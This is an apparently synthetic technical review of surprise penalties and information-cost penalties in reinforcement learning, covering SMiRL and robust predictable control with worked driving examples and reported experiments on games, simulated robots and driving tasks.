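# Negative surprise and information cost as penalties in reinforcement learning for driverless cars and robotic surgery

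## Rewards, exploration and the measurement of unpredictability

A driverless car can learn to drive by reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) tries out actions, receives a numerical reward or punishment for the results, and comes to favour the actions that have earned the highest rewards. If such a car has never crashed, it has no learnt reason to keep away from a van that weaves between lanes and brakes unpredictably, because it has not yet been punished for following one closely.

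Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, discuss subtracting a penalty from the agent's reward whenever it enters a situation it cannot predict, so that it turns back before an accident. They argue that the penalty helps if unpredictable situations are undesirable in the domain and the agent does not already expect danger in them. Their examples are erratic vehicles and robotic surgery, where the danger lies in unreliable techniques with highly variable outcomes. Such penalties existed before the paper, which adds an account of when to expect them to work.

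### States, returns and the value of an action

At each step the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and picks an action. The environment then returns a new state and a reward, which is a single number. For a driverless car, the state might include its own position and speed and those of nearby vehicles, and the action might be a steering angle and a brake pressure. The reward might be a small positive number for each metre of progress and a large negative number for a collision. A policy is the rule for choosing an action in each state, sometimes by assigning each action a probability. If the next state depends only on the current state and action, the process is a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning.

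The agent tries to maximise its return, the sum of all rewards still to come, with each further step counting for a little less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. In an example from Kevin Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 counts for 0.99¹⁵ = 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away. One can also read 1 − γ as the probability that the interaction ends at the next step. With steps of a tenth of a second, γ = 0.95 then gives the agent a horizon of about two seconds. This would be a bad choice for a car, because a collision six seconds ahead would weigh less than 5% as much as an immediate one (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046).

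The value of an action is the expected return if the agent takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. The agent has to estimate this value, mostly from past experience, and many algorithms then choose the action with the highest estimate most of the time. If each close pass of an erratic vehicle carries a 1 in 200 chance of collision, the chance of making a hundred such passes without a collision is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%. Most cars that had made a hundred close passes would therefore have had no collision in them, and if they learned from experience alone, their estimates would not reflect the danger.

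### Why a learner explores, and what it risks

An agent that always takes the action it estimates to be best may never discover a better one. Lidayan and colleagues illustrate this with a caterpillar that hatches on a weed, which is a certain source of food. A neighbouring bush has a one-in-ten chance of being better, but the caterpillar can only find out by spending energy to crawl there. The trip is worthwhile if later rewards count for enough, because a caterpillar that finds the bush bare can return to the weed for good.

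Exploration is safe only if the agent can recover from its mistakes. A car that tries following closely at speed, or a surgical robot that tries a new cutting angle on a patient, may do irreversible harm before it can use what it learns. The simplest exploration methods ignore this risk. They occasionally pick a random action or add random noise to the controls. A popular refinement gives the agent a bonus for varying its actions. Lidayan and colleagues point out that if this bonus outweighs the penalty for damage, a robot could learn to overextend its joints until it destroys itself.

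Trying actions at random also works badly when rewards are rare. Achiam and Sastry (2017), in *Surprise-Based Intrinsic Motivation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran a standard algorithm on five simulated control tasks in which the agent earns no reward until it has mastered a complicated movement. When the algorithm explored only by adding random noise, its median score was zero on every task.

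### Pseudo-rewards, and the sign of surprise

A pseudo-reward is a number added to the task reward during training to guide what the agent learns. Many pseudo-rewards are based on an engineer's knowledge of the task, such as a bonus for a football robot that stays near the ball or a penalty for bending a joint past its limit. Others are computed from the agent's own model or experience, with no outside label of good or bad, and are called intrinsic motivation. A negative one is an intrinsic penalty. Both kinds of pseudo-reward change what the agent maximises, so the best policy for the combined reward is generally not the best one for the task.

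The pseudo-reward that did best for Achiam and Sastry pays for surprise. While the agent learns its policy, it also trains a model P that gives a probability to each possible next state s′ after action a in state s. Surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what the agent then observed. The agent trains on the task reward r plus this surprise, scaled by a factor η:

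r′ = r − η log P(s′ | s, a)

The model predicts well only in regions the agent has already visited, so the bonus draws the agent to new ones. With this bonus, the agent did well on all five tasks, although the simplest task was also solved with an effectively random bonus from a model that never learnt anything. Such methods are known as curiosity, and they make up much of the research on intrinsic motivation.

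A penalty for unpredictability is the same formula with the other sign:

r′ = r + η log P(s′ | s, a)

The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so adding it to the reward acts as a penalty, which is small where the model predicts well. A curiosity bonus would reward our car for following the weaving van, whereas this penalty gives it a reason to drop back. *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) describes SMiRL, one method of this kind, as using the log-probability of each new state under a model of the states met so far in the episode. Another method, robust predictable control (RPC), penalises the information that the policy takes from its observations beyond what its model had predicted. There is no mathematical reason to prefer a penalty to a bonus, and some methods, including S-Adapt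 and Mixture of Surprises, let the agent choose between them.

### Surprise, entropy and mutual information in numbers

With logarithms to base 2, the unit of surprise is the bit. If a forecast gives rain a 50% chance, a wet or a dry day carries 1 bit of surprise. If it gives rain a 10% chance, a wet day carries 3.32 bits and a dry day 0.15. An event with a forecast probability of one in a thousand carries about 10 bits. It is a hundred times rarer than a one-in-ten event but only three times as surprising, so a single freak event does not dominate the total. The logarithm also suits reinforcement learning, which works with sums, because the surprises at each step of a journey add up to the surprise of the whole journey.

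Entropy is the average surprise expected from a forecast. It is 1 bit for the 50% forecast and 0.1 × 3.32 + 0.9 × 0.15, or 0.47 bits, for the 10% forecast. The agent can compute entropy before it acts, but it can compute surprise only once it knows the outcome.

Software tends to use natural logarithms, which give results in nats instead of bits. One nat is 1.44 bits, so this only rescales η. For continuous quantities such as the gap to the next vehicle, the model supplies a probability density instead of a probability. Achiam and Sastry used bell curves, with a neural network predicting their centre and width. Surprise then grows with the square of the prediction error, measured in widths of the curve. A wide curve reduces the surprise of a bad prediction and increases that of a good one. If the curve is very narrow, surprise can fall below zero, which turns the penalty into a reward. So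 for continuous states, only differences in surprise between situations mean much.

Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, on average: I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X) is the entropy of X and H(X|Y) is the average entropy of X that remains once Y is known. For example, suppose a bent coin lands on one side nine times in ten, but an agent does not know which side. The agent can only forecast the next toss as fifty-fifty, so the entropy is 1 bit. If it knew which side the coin favours, the entropy would be 0.47 bits. The mutual information between the bend and the toss is the difference, 0.53 bits. Because the measure is symmetrical, seeing a single toss also reduces the agent's uncertainty about the bend by 0.53 bits on average.

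### Inherent randomness and model uncertainty

The bent coin splits into something the agent could learn and something it could not, and the same holds of surprise in general. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, prove it for an agent that updates its predictions exactly as probability theory prescribes. Write h for the agent's history, s for the next state and θ for the unknown facts about the environment. Then

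average surprise = I(s; θ | h) + H(s | h, θ)

The first term is the information that the next state carries about the environment. It comes from model (epistemic) uncertainty, which is due to the agent's lack of data and shrinks as the agent learns. The second term is inherent randomness, or aleatoric uncertainty, which remains however much data the agent gathers. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with a coin toss and the Swahili word *kichwa*. Someone may be just as unsure whether the coin will land heads or tails as whether the word means "head" or "tail", but a dictionary can resolve only the uncertainty about the word.

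In traffic, a car faces inherent randomness when another driver approaches an amber light, because some drivers brake and others accelerate. A million recorded approaches would establish the proportions but still not show what the next driver will do. The car faces model uncertainty when it meets a tram for the first time, having learnt to drive in a town without any. Its model spreads the forecast widely, although a tram runs on rails and is about the most predictable thing on the road. Some weeks of driving in the new town would remove this uncertainty, but on the first day the two situations can produce exactly the same surprise. The erratic van is probably a mixture, since the car does not yet know what sort of driver this is, and could not predict the next swerve even if it did.

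The line between randomness and model uncertainty is less firm than the definitions suggest. Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that whether uncertainty is reducible depends on what one holds fixed, because a new input can separate cases that previously looked like pure chance. A camera that detected whether the other driver was already slowing down would make part of the amber-light randomness predictable. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) disputes the common definition of model uncertainty as whatever more data would remove. Some of it remains however much data the agent gathers of the kind it already collects, and goes away only with data from another source. For example, a million miles on dry roads give a car no more information about black ice than a thousand do. More experience therefore reduces this uncertainty only if it is the right kind, and for a car or a surgical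 robot that may be experience one wants to avoid.

A model can also be confident and wrong. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show an image-recognition network that misclassified two photographs, each with a certainty above 80%. They also cite an early fatal accident in a self-driving car, the first after 130 million miles of testing. Two engineers attributed it to extremely rare circumstances and a failure to consider model uncertainty. In such cases the entropy of the forecast stays low until the event, and a penalty on surprise would apply only afterwards.

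Inherent randomness is a long-standing problem for curiosity methods. An agent rewarded for surprise can get stuck watching a television that flips channels at random, because it never stops being surprising. Achiam and Sastry saw the problem and hoped that the agent would find the task's real rewards before it mattered. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, construct a case where the best policy can be worked out exactly. A machine has an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start the agent makes a permanent choice between inspecting the machine and playing with a display. Inspecting reveals whether the alarm will ever ring and then leaves the display dark. Playing shows random digits and colours whose odds the agent already knows. If the agent is rewarded for surprise, the best policy is to play, for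 every discount factor below 1. If it is penalized for surprise, the best policy is to inspect, largely because a dark display incurs no penalty. The penalized agent can thus end up better informed than the rewarded one, largely as a side effect of avoiding the random display.

A surprise penalty applies to the whole sum in the formula above. The penalty for the amber light continues for as long as the car drives. The penalty for the tram is heavy at first and shrinks as the car meets more trams, but it also discourages the car from meeting them. Furutanpey and Dustdar propose a reward that separates the two terms by rewarding what the agent learns about its environment and subtracting a weighted penalty for the randomness of the transitions. Under such a reward, the car would have a reason to investigate the tram but would still avoid the amber light.

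## Negative surprise: rewarding an agent for familiar states

*SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019), short for surprise minimizing reinforcement learning, rewards an agent for reaching states that resemble those it has already met. This is the simplest penalty on unpredictability, and it does not try to separate inherent randomness from model uncertainty. Lidayan and colleagues cite SMiRL for negative surprise, a pseudo-reward equal to minus the surprise, so their case for driverless cars and surgical robots depends partly on what SMiRL measures and how it has performed in tests.

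In its pure form, SMiRL rewards the agent only for familiarity, with no reward for tasks such as clearing rows in Tetris or staying on its feet. Any skill the agent picks up is a by-product of keeping its surroundings as they were.

### The algorithm

Training consists of episodes, such as one game or one car journey. Within an episode, the agent repeats four steps:

1. It observes the new state that follows its last action.
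2. It scores this state by its log-probability under a density, which is a curve or table with high values for the kinds of state met so far in the episode. The score is the reward.
3. It adds the state to its record of the episode and refits the density.
4. It chooses the next action.

Written as a formula, the reward at step t is

r = log p(sₜ | θₜ₋₁)

where θₜ₋₁ stands for the parameters of the density fitted to the states before sₜ. Scoring comes before refitting because a state that had already entered the record would raise its own probability. Meanwhile, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm uses the collected states, actions and rewards to improve the policy. At the end of the episode the agent discards the density and keeps the policy.

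For a Tetris board, the density can be a list of frequencies, one per cell. Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, including Berseth, re-implemented SMiRL in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They set each cell's frequency to the share of past steps in which a block occupied it. If that share is 1 in 20, finding the cell occupied carries 3.0 nats of surprise and finding it empty carries 0.05. The board's surprise is the sum over all its cells, so a pile that fills ten such cells adds about 30 nats. Clearing rows brings the board closer to its nearly empty starting state, which gives an agent a reason to clear them even if it knows nothing of the rules.

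### A worked example: the gap to the vehicle in front

Suppose a car has followed another vehicle at an average gap of 20 m, with a standard deviation of 2 m, and the density is a bell curve. The surprise of a gap x is then

½ log 2π + log σ + (x − μ)² / 2σ²

where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation. The first two terms come to 0.92 + 0.69, so a gap of exactly 20 m has a surprise of about 1.6 nats. A gap of 26 m lies three standard deviations out. The last term then adds 4.5, for a total of about 6.1 nats.

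A gap of 14 m also carries a penalty of 6.1 nats. The penalty is therefore the same for falling back as for closing in, although only closing in is dangerous.

The penalty fades as the car gets used to a new gap. If the curve is fitted to 50 earlier measurements and the gap then stays at 26 m, the surprise drops from 6.1 nats to 5.4 at the next step, 3.5 after ten steps and 2.5 after fifty, because each refit moves the curve towards 26 m and widens it. The penalty stays higher if the gap keeps changing. When an erratic van makes the gap vary around 20 m with a standard deviation of 6 m, the average penalty per step is 3.2 nats even after the curve has fully adjusted, compared with 2.1 behind the steady vehicle. So far, the penalty behaves as the argument for it requires.

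But the car is also penalized for leaving. Suppose it has followed the van for 100 steps (ten seconds at ten steps a second) and then drops back to a steady gap of 40 m. The penalty for the first step there is about 8.3 nats, because the density covers only the gaps from when the car was following the van. After that, a single bell curve has to cover both 20 m and 40 m, and the average penalty per step takes about 400 steps to fall back to 3.2 nats. The steady gap therefore carries the higher penalty for forty seconds, and a car with a short horizon would stay behind the van. Because SMiRL rewards familiar states, it can reward an agent that starts an episode in trouble for staying there.

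### The entropy bound behind the reward

The reward has a justification in information theory. Let d be the true distribution of the states that a policy reaches at step t. The agent does not know d, but its average surprise under any fixed density p is never below the entropy of d:

H(sₜ) = E[−log d(sₜ)] ≤ E[−log p(sₜ)]

If it rains on 10% of days, for example, the entropy is 0.47 bits a day. Someone who forecasts a 50% chance of rain every day has an average surprise of 1 bit, and the excess of 0.53 bits measures how badly the forecast fits. Average surprise is never less than entropy, so its sum over an episode is an upper bound on the total entropy of the agent's states. A policy that reduces surprise lowers this bound, mostly by keeping the agent to a narrower range of states.

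SMiRL's density depends on what has already happened in the episode, so the surprise bounds only the entropy that remains given the episode so far. For example, an agent that parks on the left in half of its episodes and on the right in the other half has 1 bit of entropy in its position across episodes, but hardly any surprise after the first few steps of each. This seems harmless for a car, because what matters is order within each journey.

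### Why the policy must see the density

Refitting the density makes learning harder because the reward for the same state changes over time. In the example, a gap of 26 m earned the car −6.1 nats, then −3.5 and then −2.5. If the policy's only input were the gap, the problem would no longer be a Markov decision process, because the reward would not depend only on the state and the action.

Berseth and colleagues therefore add the density's parameters θ and the step number t to the policy's input. For the car, θ is the mean and standard deviation of the gaps so far, and t determines how far one more measurement will move them. A gap of 26 m shifts a mean of 20 m by 1 m after five measurements, but by only 12 cm after fifty. With s, θ and t together as the state, the reward is again a fixed function, and any standard algorithm can learn from it. The policy can also take into account how its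 actions will change the density. It can choose actions that cause a burst of surprise now but a long period of low surprise later, provided the discount factor is high enough for the later steps to count.

### Tests without a task reward

Berseth and colleagues tested SMiRL on video games and a simulated humanoid robot. For the games they used DQN (deep Q-network), which trains a neural network to estimate the value of each action. For the humanoid they used TRPO (trust region policy optimization), which changes the policy in small steps. They used six seeds for the games and twelve for the humanoid, where each seed is a training run that differs from the others only in its random numbers.

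The experiments compared SMiRL with two curiosity methods and with an "Oracle" that learns from the task reward. The Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) rewards the agent for errors in predicting what happens next. Random network distillation (RND) trains one network to copy the output of another, randomly initialised network, and rewards the agent for states where the copying error is high, a sign that the state is new.

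In Tetris, the SMiRL agents learned to clear rows and keep the game going, whereas the curiosity methods reward agents for creating unusual boards. Hugessen and colleagues replicated this success with five seeds. Their surprise-minimizing agent regularly lasted the full 200 steps of an episode, and surprise was a better training signal than the game's own reward, probably because that reward was zero until the agent lost, while surprise changes with every block.

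The tests in VizDoom, a research version of the shooter Doom, used two scenarios. In TakeCover, monsters throw fireballs and the player can only move left or right. In DefendTheLine, enemies also advance and the player can shoot them. SMiRL agents learned to protect themselves in both, again without a reward for it. The humanoid faced situations such as sliding towards a cliff edge or standing on a pedestal while forces pushed it. SMiRL agents learned to avoid falls, which are very surprising to an agent that has been upright because they change the position of the whole body at once.

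All of these experiments took place in simulation, and the agents fell and died while learning, so the results are limited as evidence about avoiding danger before the first accident. SMiRL penalizes the agent when it reaches a surprising state. The agent can therefore learn from a fall much as it would from an ordinary penalty for falling, except that nobody has to define a fall. To avoid even the first fall, the agent would need an earlier warning that is itself surprising, such as the van's weaving. The experiments did not separate the effect of such warnings from the effect of the accidents that follow them.

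Another limit of a surprise penalty is that it does little to make an agent look for a safe place, though it can keep the agent in one it has found. In a maze called the haunted house, enemies pursue the agent, which can escape into a safe room, but the doors on the way are in different places in every episode. The agent has to accept more surprise now to have less later. SMiRL needed an additional bonus for rarely visited states in this maze.

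A penalty at every step gives the agent a reason to end the episode early. At 2.1 nats a step, a journey of 1,000 steps incurs a total penalty of 2,100 nats, while one that ends in a crash after 100 steps incurs 210. Agents in Doom and Tetris did end episodes early until Berseth and colleagues changed the rules. In Doom they switched on "god mode", in which the player cannot die. In Tetris they used "soft resets", which empty an overfull board and let the episode continue, so that losing causes a sudden and surprising change of scene. A driving simulator that stops at the first collision would need a similar change, or a separate collision penalty larger than the step penalties the agent avoids by crashing.

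Whether the agent gains by ending an episode can even depend on the unit of measurement. If the car records its gap in tens of metres instead of metres, σ becomes 0.2, and the average reward for a step behind the steady vehicle rises from −2.1 to 0.2 nats. The appendix of *SMiRL* gives the formula for a bell curve without the constant ½ log 2π, which likewise raises the reward by 0.92 nats a step. Both changes affect whether a long journey scores better than a short one, although they don't affect which of two gaps scores better at a given step.

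### Adding a task and prior experience

A driverless car has to reach a destination and a surgical robot has to perform an operation, so the familiarity score can only be added to their task reward, multiplied by a weight η. The choice of weight matters a good deal, and the best value depends on the scale of the task reward. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) applies this combination to a simulation of energy pricing, where a weight of about 0.12 worked best. Energy use was steadier throughout training than with the same learning algorithm without the SMiRL term. This is some evidence that the penalty makes an environment more stable while the agent is still exploring it, when a car or a robot would need it most, though erratic energy use is a much milder problem than a collision.

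Berseth and colleagues also combined SMiRL with a reward for walking. In one variant, they put eight recorded walks of 256 steps each, or 2,048 states, into the density beforehand instead of starting from an empty record. Upright walking is then familiar from the first step, and a stumble is surprising even before the humanoid has taken a normal stride in the episode.

This variant suits the two domains better than the pure form. Recordings of competent driving could supply the initial density, so the van's swinging gap in the example would count as unusual from the start instead of becoming the norm for the journey. If the recordings included steady gaps of 40 m, dropping back would incur little penalty. But the knowledge of safety would then come from whoever decides which recordings count as normal, even though nobody labels any state as dangerous, and the agent would have a reason to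 imitate those recordings. For surgery, the density would be only as good as its coverage of patients, because an unusual anatomy would be as surprising as a slipped instrument.

### Stable and unstable environments

Berseth and colleagues, who presented SMiRL at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2021, took the idea from biology. The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle starts from the fact that an organism can survive only in a narrow range of states, for instance with a body temperature near 37 °C, while its surroundings keep pushing it out of that range. It therefore has to keep the entropy of its states low, which in the long run means avoiding surprise. In Friston's theory, the organism does this by reducing variational free energy, which is never smaller than the surprise and is easier to compute. SMiRL instead calculates surprise directly from a simple probability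 density.

The theory has to explain why people don't stay in a dark room, where nothing surprising happens. Friston's answer, as Furutanpey and Dustdar recount it, is that organisms have built-in expectations. An organism that expects to be fed, for example, would find hunger surprising. A SMiRL agent has no such expectations unless prior data supplies them, so it can end up staying where little happens.

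For this reason Berseth and colleagues intend SMiRL for unstable environments, in which disorder grows unless the agent acts to limit it. Tetris is unstable because the blocks keep coming. A motionless maze is stable because a player who stands still sees no change.

The authors compared the entropy of a trained agent's states with that of an agent that acts at random. The trained agent's entropy is lower by 43.4 in DefendTheLine and by 10.4 in Tetris, so control makes both of these worlds more orderly. In Berzerk, an Atari game in which the player runs through rooms full of hostile robots, it is higher by 14.3, because a good player survives to see more rooms. The authors expect SMiRL to do poorly on most Atari games because these games reward a player for reaching new places, while doing nothing is already predictable.

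The experiments by Hugessen and colleagues are consistent with this. On a large map where butterflies fly about at random, the surprise-minimizing agent learned to catch them, since a caught butterfly causes no further surprise. In a static maze, it stood still. On the Atari game Freeway, in which the player guides a chicken across a busy road, it scored zero. In simplified versions of Seaquest, Space Invaders and Asterix, a random agent had about the same entropy as one trained on the game's own reward, so low entropy did not indicate good play. Hugessen and colleagues propose a switching method called S-Adapt.

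Whether road traffic counts as stable depends on which variables the density is fitted to. A competent driver reaches more streets than a car that steers at random and soon hits a kerb, so the entropy of the car's position rises with skill. The entropy of its distance from the lane centre should fall, because a competent driver varies that distance less. A density fitted to whole camera images would mix both kinds of variation and might well reward the car for staying parked. One fitted only to lane position and the gap ahead would come much closer to the conditions in which SMiRL has worked, but an engineer would have to choose those quantities, and so judge in advance where the danger lies.

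### A test with a predator

*Of Mice and Machines* (Han, Espinosa and colleagues, 2025), an independent test, had less encouraging results. It compared mice with reinforcement learning agents in an arena with obstacles, where a robot predator chased the mice and puffed air at any it caught. In a simulated copy of the arena, the agent earned +1 for reaching the goal uncaught and −1 for a puff. It could see the predator only when nothing blocked its view. The agent used TD-MPC2, an algorithm that plans ahead with a learned model of its environment.

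Mice reached the goal uncaught in 86% of runs and the agent in about 80%, but mice hesitated at the start in about 28% of runs and the agent never did. Ideally, a surprise penalty would make the agent show this kind of caution before any predator is in sight.

Adding a SMiRL term did not make the agent hesitate. It still walked straight in and mostly kept to its old routes. Han and colleagues had also found that multiplying the agent's bad experiences by 200 in training made its routes more varied, and the SMiRL term seemed to cancel some of that gain. They blame the uniformity of the penalty, which applies to every unlikely change, including an escape from a dangerous place to a safe one. A different penalty worked better, one that applies where the agent's value estimates vary widely between actions, as they do when the predator comes close. With this penalty and the magnified bad experiences,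 the agent hesitated in about 32% of runs.

The result is weaker evidence against SMiRL than it appears. The test measured surprise by the prediction error of the agent's model, rather than by a density fitted to the episode. The reward formula in the paper also has the opposite sign to the one in *SMiRL*. Taken literally, it would reward the agent for surprise, although the text describes a penalty. The complaint about uniformity still applies to the original method, since the car in the example receives the same 6.1-nat penalty for backing away to 26 m as for closing in to 14 m.

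Furutanpey and Dustdar's proposed reward, which has separate terms for learning and randomness, has had even less testing. They have tried it on two small grid worlds, one with butterflies and one with a maze, and have left detailed comparisons with other methods to a later study.

### Familiar states and predictable journeys

SMiRL's density also ignores the order in which states occur. *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization* (Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent that moves back and forth between two states. Anyone who knows its present state can predict the next one almost perfectly. But the agent spends half its time in each state, so a density over visited states gives each a probability of one half, and SMiRL's penalty is 1 bit at every step. Similarly, a car's slowing from 110 to 50 km/h at a motorway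 exit is entirely foreseeable, but a density fitted to motorway speeds gives 50 km/h a very low probability.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues instead penalise the entropy rate, which is the average uncertainty about the next state for an observer who knows the states before it. Their agent maximises its expected return minus a constant k times this rate. To make the penalty learnable, they train a model of the environment and charge each action a in state s for the entropy of its possible outcomes:

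−Σ P(s′ | s, a) log P(s′ | s, a)

with the sum running over all possible next states s′. This charge leaves out the randomness in the policy's own choice of action, so it does not directly discourage the agent from trying things out. Their purpose is to make robots easier for people to predict, which is a different matter from keeping a robot out of danger. Even so, the formula answers two of the difficulties with the gap example. It charges for the uncertainty of the forecast instead of the size of the change, and a good model can supply it before anything has happened. Leaving the motorway would then cost the car very little, while following the van would cost it something at every step, whether or not the van swerved.

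## Information cost: charging an agent for what it must observe

Most of what a car's cameras record has no bearing on how it should drive. *Robust Predictable Control* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) gives the example of a lane-keeping system, which may receive millions of bits from its camera but needs only the few that describe the car's orientation in its lane. A penalty on the whole state applies to leaves blowing across the verge as well as to a swerving van. The paper's method, RPC, applies an information cost, which penalizes only information that the policy uses and the model did not predict. The agent can reduce this penalty by ignoring detail and by staying in places where it can safely do so.

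### Encoder, model, policy and price

RPC trains three neural networks together. An encoder φ turns each state s into a representation z, a list of numbers (50 in most of the experiments). It produces a bell curve for each number and draws the number from that curve, so a wider curve conveys the state less precisely. Before the next state arrives, a model m predicts its representation from the current representation and the action, also as bell curves. The policy chooses its action from the representation alone, so whatever the encoder leaves out of z cannot affect how the car drives.

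The remaining part is a price λ per unit of information. With s′ for the next state and z′ for its representation, the agent trains on the reward

r̃ = r + λ [log m(z′ | z, a) − log φ(z′ | s′)]

The second logarithm sets the penalty before the first is subtracted from it. It is high when the encoder's curve is narrow, meaning the reading is precise. The first logarithm is high when the model expected that reading. Eysenbach and colleagues call it a "refund" and compare it to bits-back coding, a compression technique in which the sender recovers some of the bits already used. If the model's prediction exactly matches the encoder's output, the two terms cancel and the observation adds no penalty.

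If the representation has to record whether the driver approaching an amber light brakes or accelerates, and the model gives each a 50% chance, the information cost is 1 bit. If the brake lights are already on and the model correctly gives braking a 99% chance, the information cost drops to an average of 0.08 bits.

For bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, the average information cost is half the squared distance between the model's centre and the encoder's. It is 2 nats when the prediction is off by 2, and 0.02 nats when it is off by 0.2. The cost of each draw varies because z′ is random. When the centres are 2 apart, about 16% of draws land closer to the model's centre and have a negative cost, but the average is never below zero.

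The engineer chooses an information budget instead of setting the penalty weight λ directly. After each batch of training data, RPC raises λ if the average information cost was over the budget and lowers it if the cost was under. Eysenbach and colleagues give budgets in bits, but their formulas imply natural logarithms, so their reported values are probably in nats.

The penalty weight λ starts at one millionth, so the agent is barely penalized early in training, when its driving is clumsiest. The optimizer typically changes log λ by up to about 0.0003 per update, so λ would take roughly 46,000 updates to reach 1 even if the cost stayed over budget throughout. A higher starting weight might not help much, because an untrained model predicts badly everywhere and its errors would not distinguish the van from everything else.

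### What the agent observes and where it goes

Blurring a reading lowers its information cost. If both bell curves in the example were four times as wide, the information cost of the same error of 2 would fall from 2 nats to 0.125 nats. The penalty therefore favors an encoder that blurs every number that does not help the agent earn its task reward. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, an agent without a budget used all 50 numbers. One with a budget of 10 bits per observation used ten of them, and one with 0.3 bits used two. The agent with the 10-bit budget used most of its bits on observations that were worth more in future reward.

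The charge also changes how the agent moves, because it is part of the reward and so affects the estimated value of every action. A car that plans to cross just ahead of the driver at the amber light has to observe what that driver does, while a car that hangs back can act the same way whatever the driver does and so incurs no charge. Similarly, a simulated walking robot needed more information each time a foot touched the ground, so the compressed agent (the one with a tight information budget) took longer strides.

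Lidayan and colleagues put information cost in the same class as negative surprise because both lower the apparent value of going to places where things are hard to predict.

### Two driving tasks

Eysenbach and colleagues tested RPC on a simulated two-way road, where the agent's task was to drive as fast as possible without hitting other vehicles. In one version, the car could pass others by moving into the oncoming lane. Agents with smaller budgets passed fewer cars, probably because passing requires precise knowledge of where several vehicles are.

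In the other version, the car had to stay in its lane, and the reward was (x/2000)¹⁰, where x is the distance travelled. This formula encourages aggressive driving, since a car that gets 10% further earns 2.6 times as much. Even so, an agent with a budget of 0.1 bits per observation stayed further behind other cars than an uncompressed agent did. The agent used more bits per observation when it was within 15 m of another car, and it could avoid using these extra bits by staying more than 30 m behind.

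These results support one step in Lidayan and colleagues' argument, that the cost rises as the car nears another vehicle, before the two touch, and that the agent responds by keeping its distance. They are weaker evidence that the charge prevents a first accident, because they describe how the agents drove after training, which took 100,000 steps in the passing task and 200,000 in the following task. Eysenbach and colleagues also measured passing and following distance, not collisions. In the passing task, the agent at first crashed so often that they added a penalty of 50 for each crash, so part of its caution may come from that penalty rather than the information cost.

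### Earlier information bottlenecks

An information bottleneck is a limit on the information that passes from a system's input to its output, or a charge for it. The idea is older than RPC. *IAPO* (2026) credits Still and Precup with showing in 2012 that an agent which minimizes its information cost while keeping its reward at a set level will explore in a particular way, choosing each action with a probability that grows exponentially with its value. *Rate-Constrained Remote Contextual Bandits* (2022) gives the objective that several later methods share:

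expected return − β I(S; A)

Here I(S; A) is the mutual information between states and actions, and β sets how heavily it is penalized. An agent that took the same action in every state would have no information cost.

*Drop-Bottleneck* (2021) lists several methods from 2019 that build on this idea. InfoBot made the policy depend less on its current goal, so its skills would carry over to other goals. Information Bottleneck Actor Critic compressed the agent's states to help it cope with unfamiliar ones. Curiosity-Bottleneck used compression as a signal for exploration, which is nearly the opposite of a penalty for entering unpredictable places. None of the three was designed mainly to avoid accidents.

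The earlier methods that Eysenbach and colleagues compared with RPC compress each observation separately. They use a fixed bell curve where RPC uses its model, so they penalize the agent even for information it could have predicted. In steady traffic, a car would incur a penalty for the same facts at every step.

The refund makes a large difference when the agent is limited to few bits per observation. On Walker, a simulated two-legged robot, RPC earned a return of 3,562 with 0.3 bits per observation. A bottleneck combined with a recurrent network, which has a memory of earlier observations, earned 1,978. The other two bottleneck methods earned about 530, although one of them also included the information cost in its reward. RPC did better than the other methods on almost all of the six tasks, each with five training runs. It may have outperformed the recurrent network partly because it is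 easier to train, since a recurrent network could in theory learn the same strategy.

An information cost does not by itself make an agent cautious. If the representation is the action itself and the model always predicts that every action is equally likely, the information cost becomes the bonus for varied actions that could lead a robot to overextend its joints, because random actions use no information from the state. RPC prefers predictable places because its model makes real predictions, so safety depends heavily on the quality of that model.

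### Missing observations, attacks and changed conditions

An agent that needs little information should cope better when some of it is missing or wrong. Eysenbach and colleagues randomly withheld observations from agents that had always received them in training. RPC filled each gap with its model's prediction. With no observations missing, it did about as well as the alternatives, which included standard agents with a separately trained model. As more went missing, RPC did better than all of them. This could help a surgical robot whose camera is briefly covered by smoke or blood, provided that nothing unexpected happens while the camera is covered.

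Eysenbach and colleagues also attacked Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, by searching for the small changes to its state that would do the most harm. Agents that used 3 bits or more per observation ended up on their backs, while those that used fewer stayed upright. When the attack changed only the robot's observations, at every step of an episode, agents with smaller bit budgets also earned more reward. Compressed agents coped better when the robot's body was heavier or more slippery, too. The researchers used much larger changes than earlier studies had, because standard reinforcement learning already coped with small ones.

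All of these tests measure how well an agent withstands a disturbance, not whether it avoids dangerous places. A car that can tolerate glare in its camera or a wet road may still have fewer accidents.

### A bound on the loss from acting blind

Suppose the agent stops observing and relies entirely on its model's predictions. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that its expected return then falls by at most

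R_max √(C/2)

where R_max is the highest possible return and C is the information budget for a whole episode, in nats. The proof has two steps. The information cost measures how far the journeys of the observing agent differ in probability from those of the blind one, and a standard inequality turns this difference into a limit on the difference in return.

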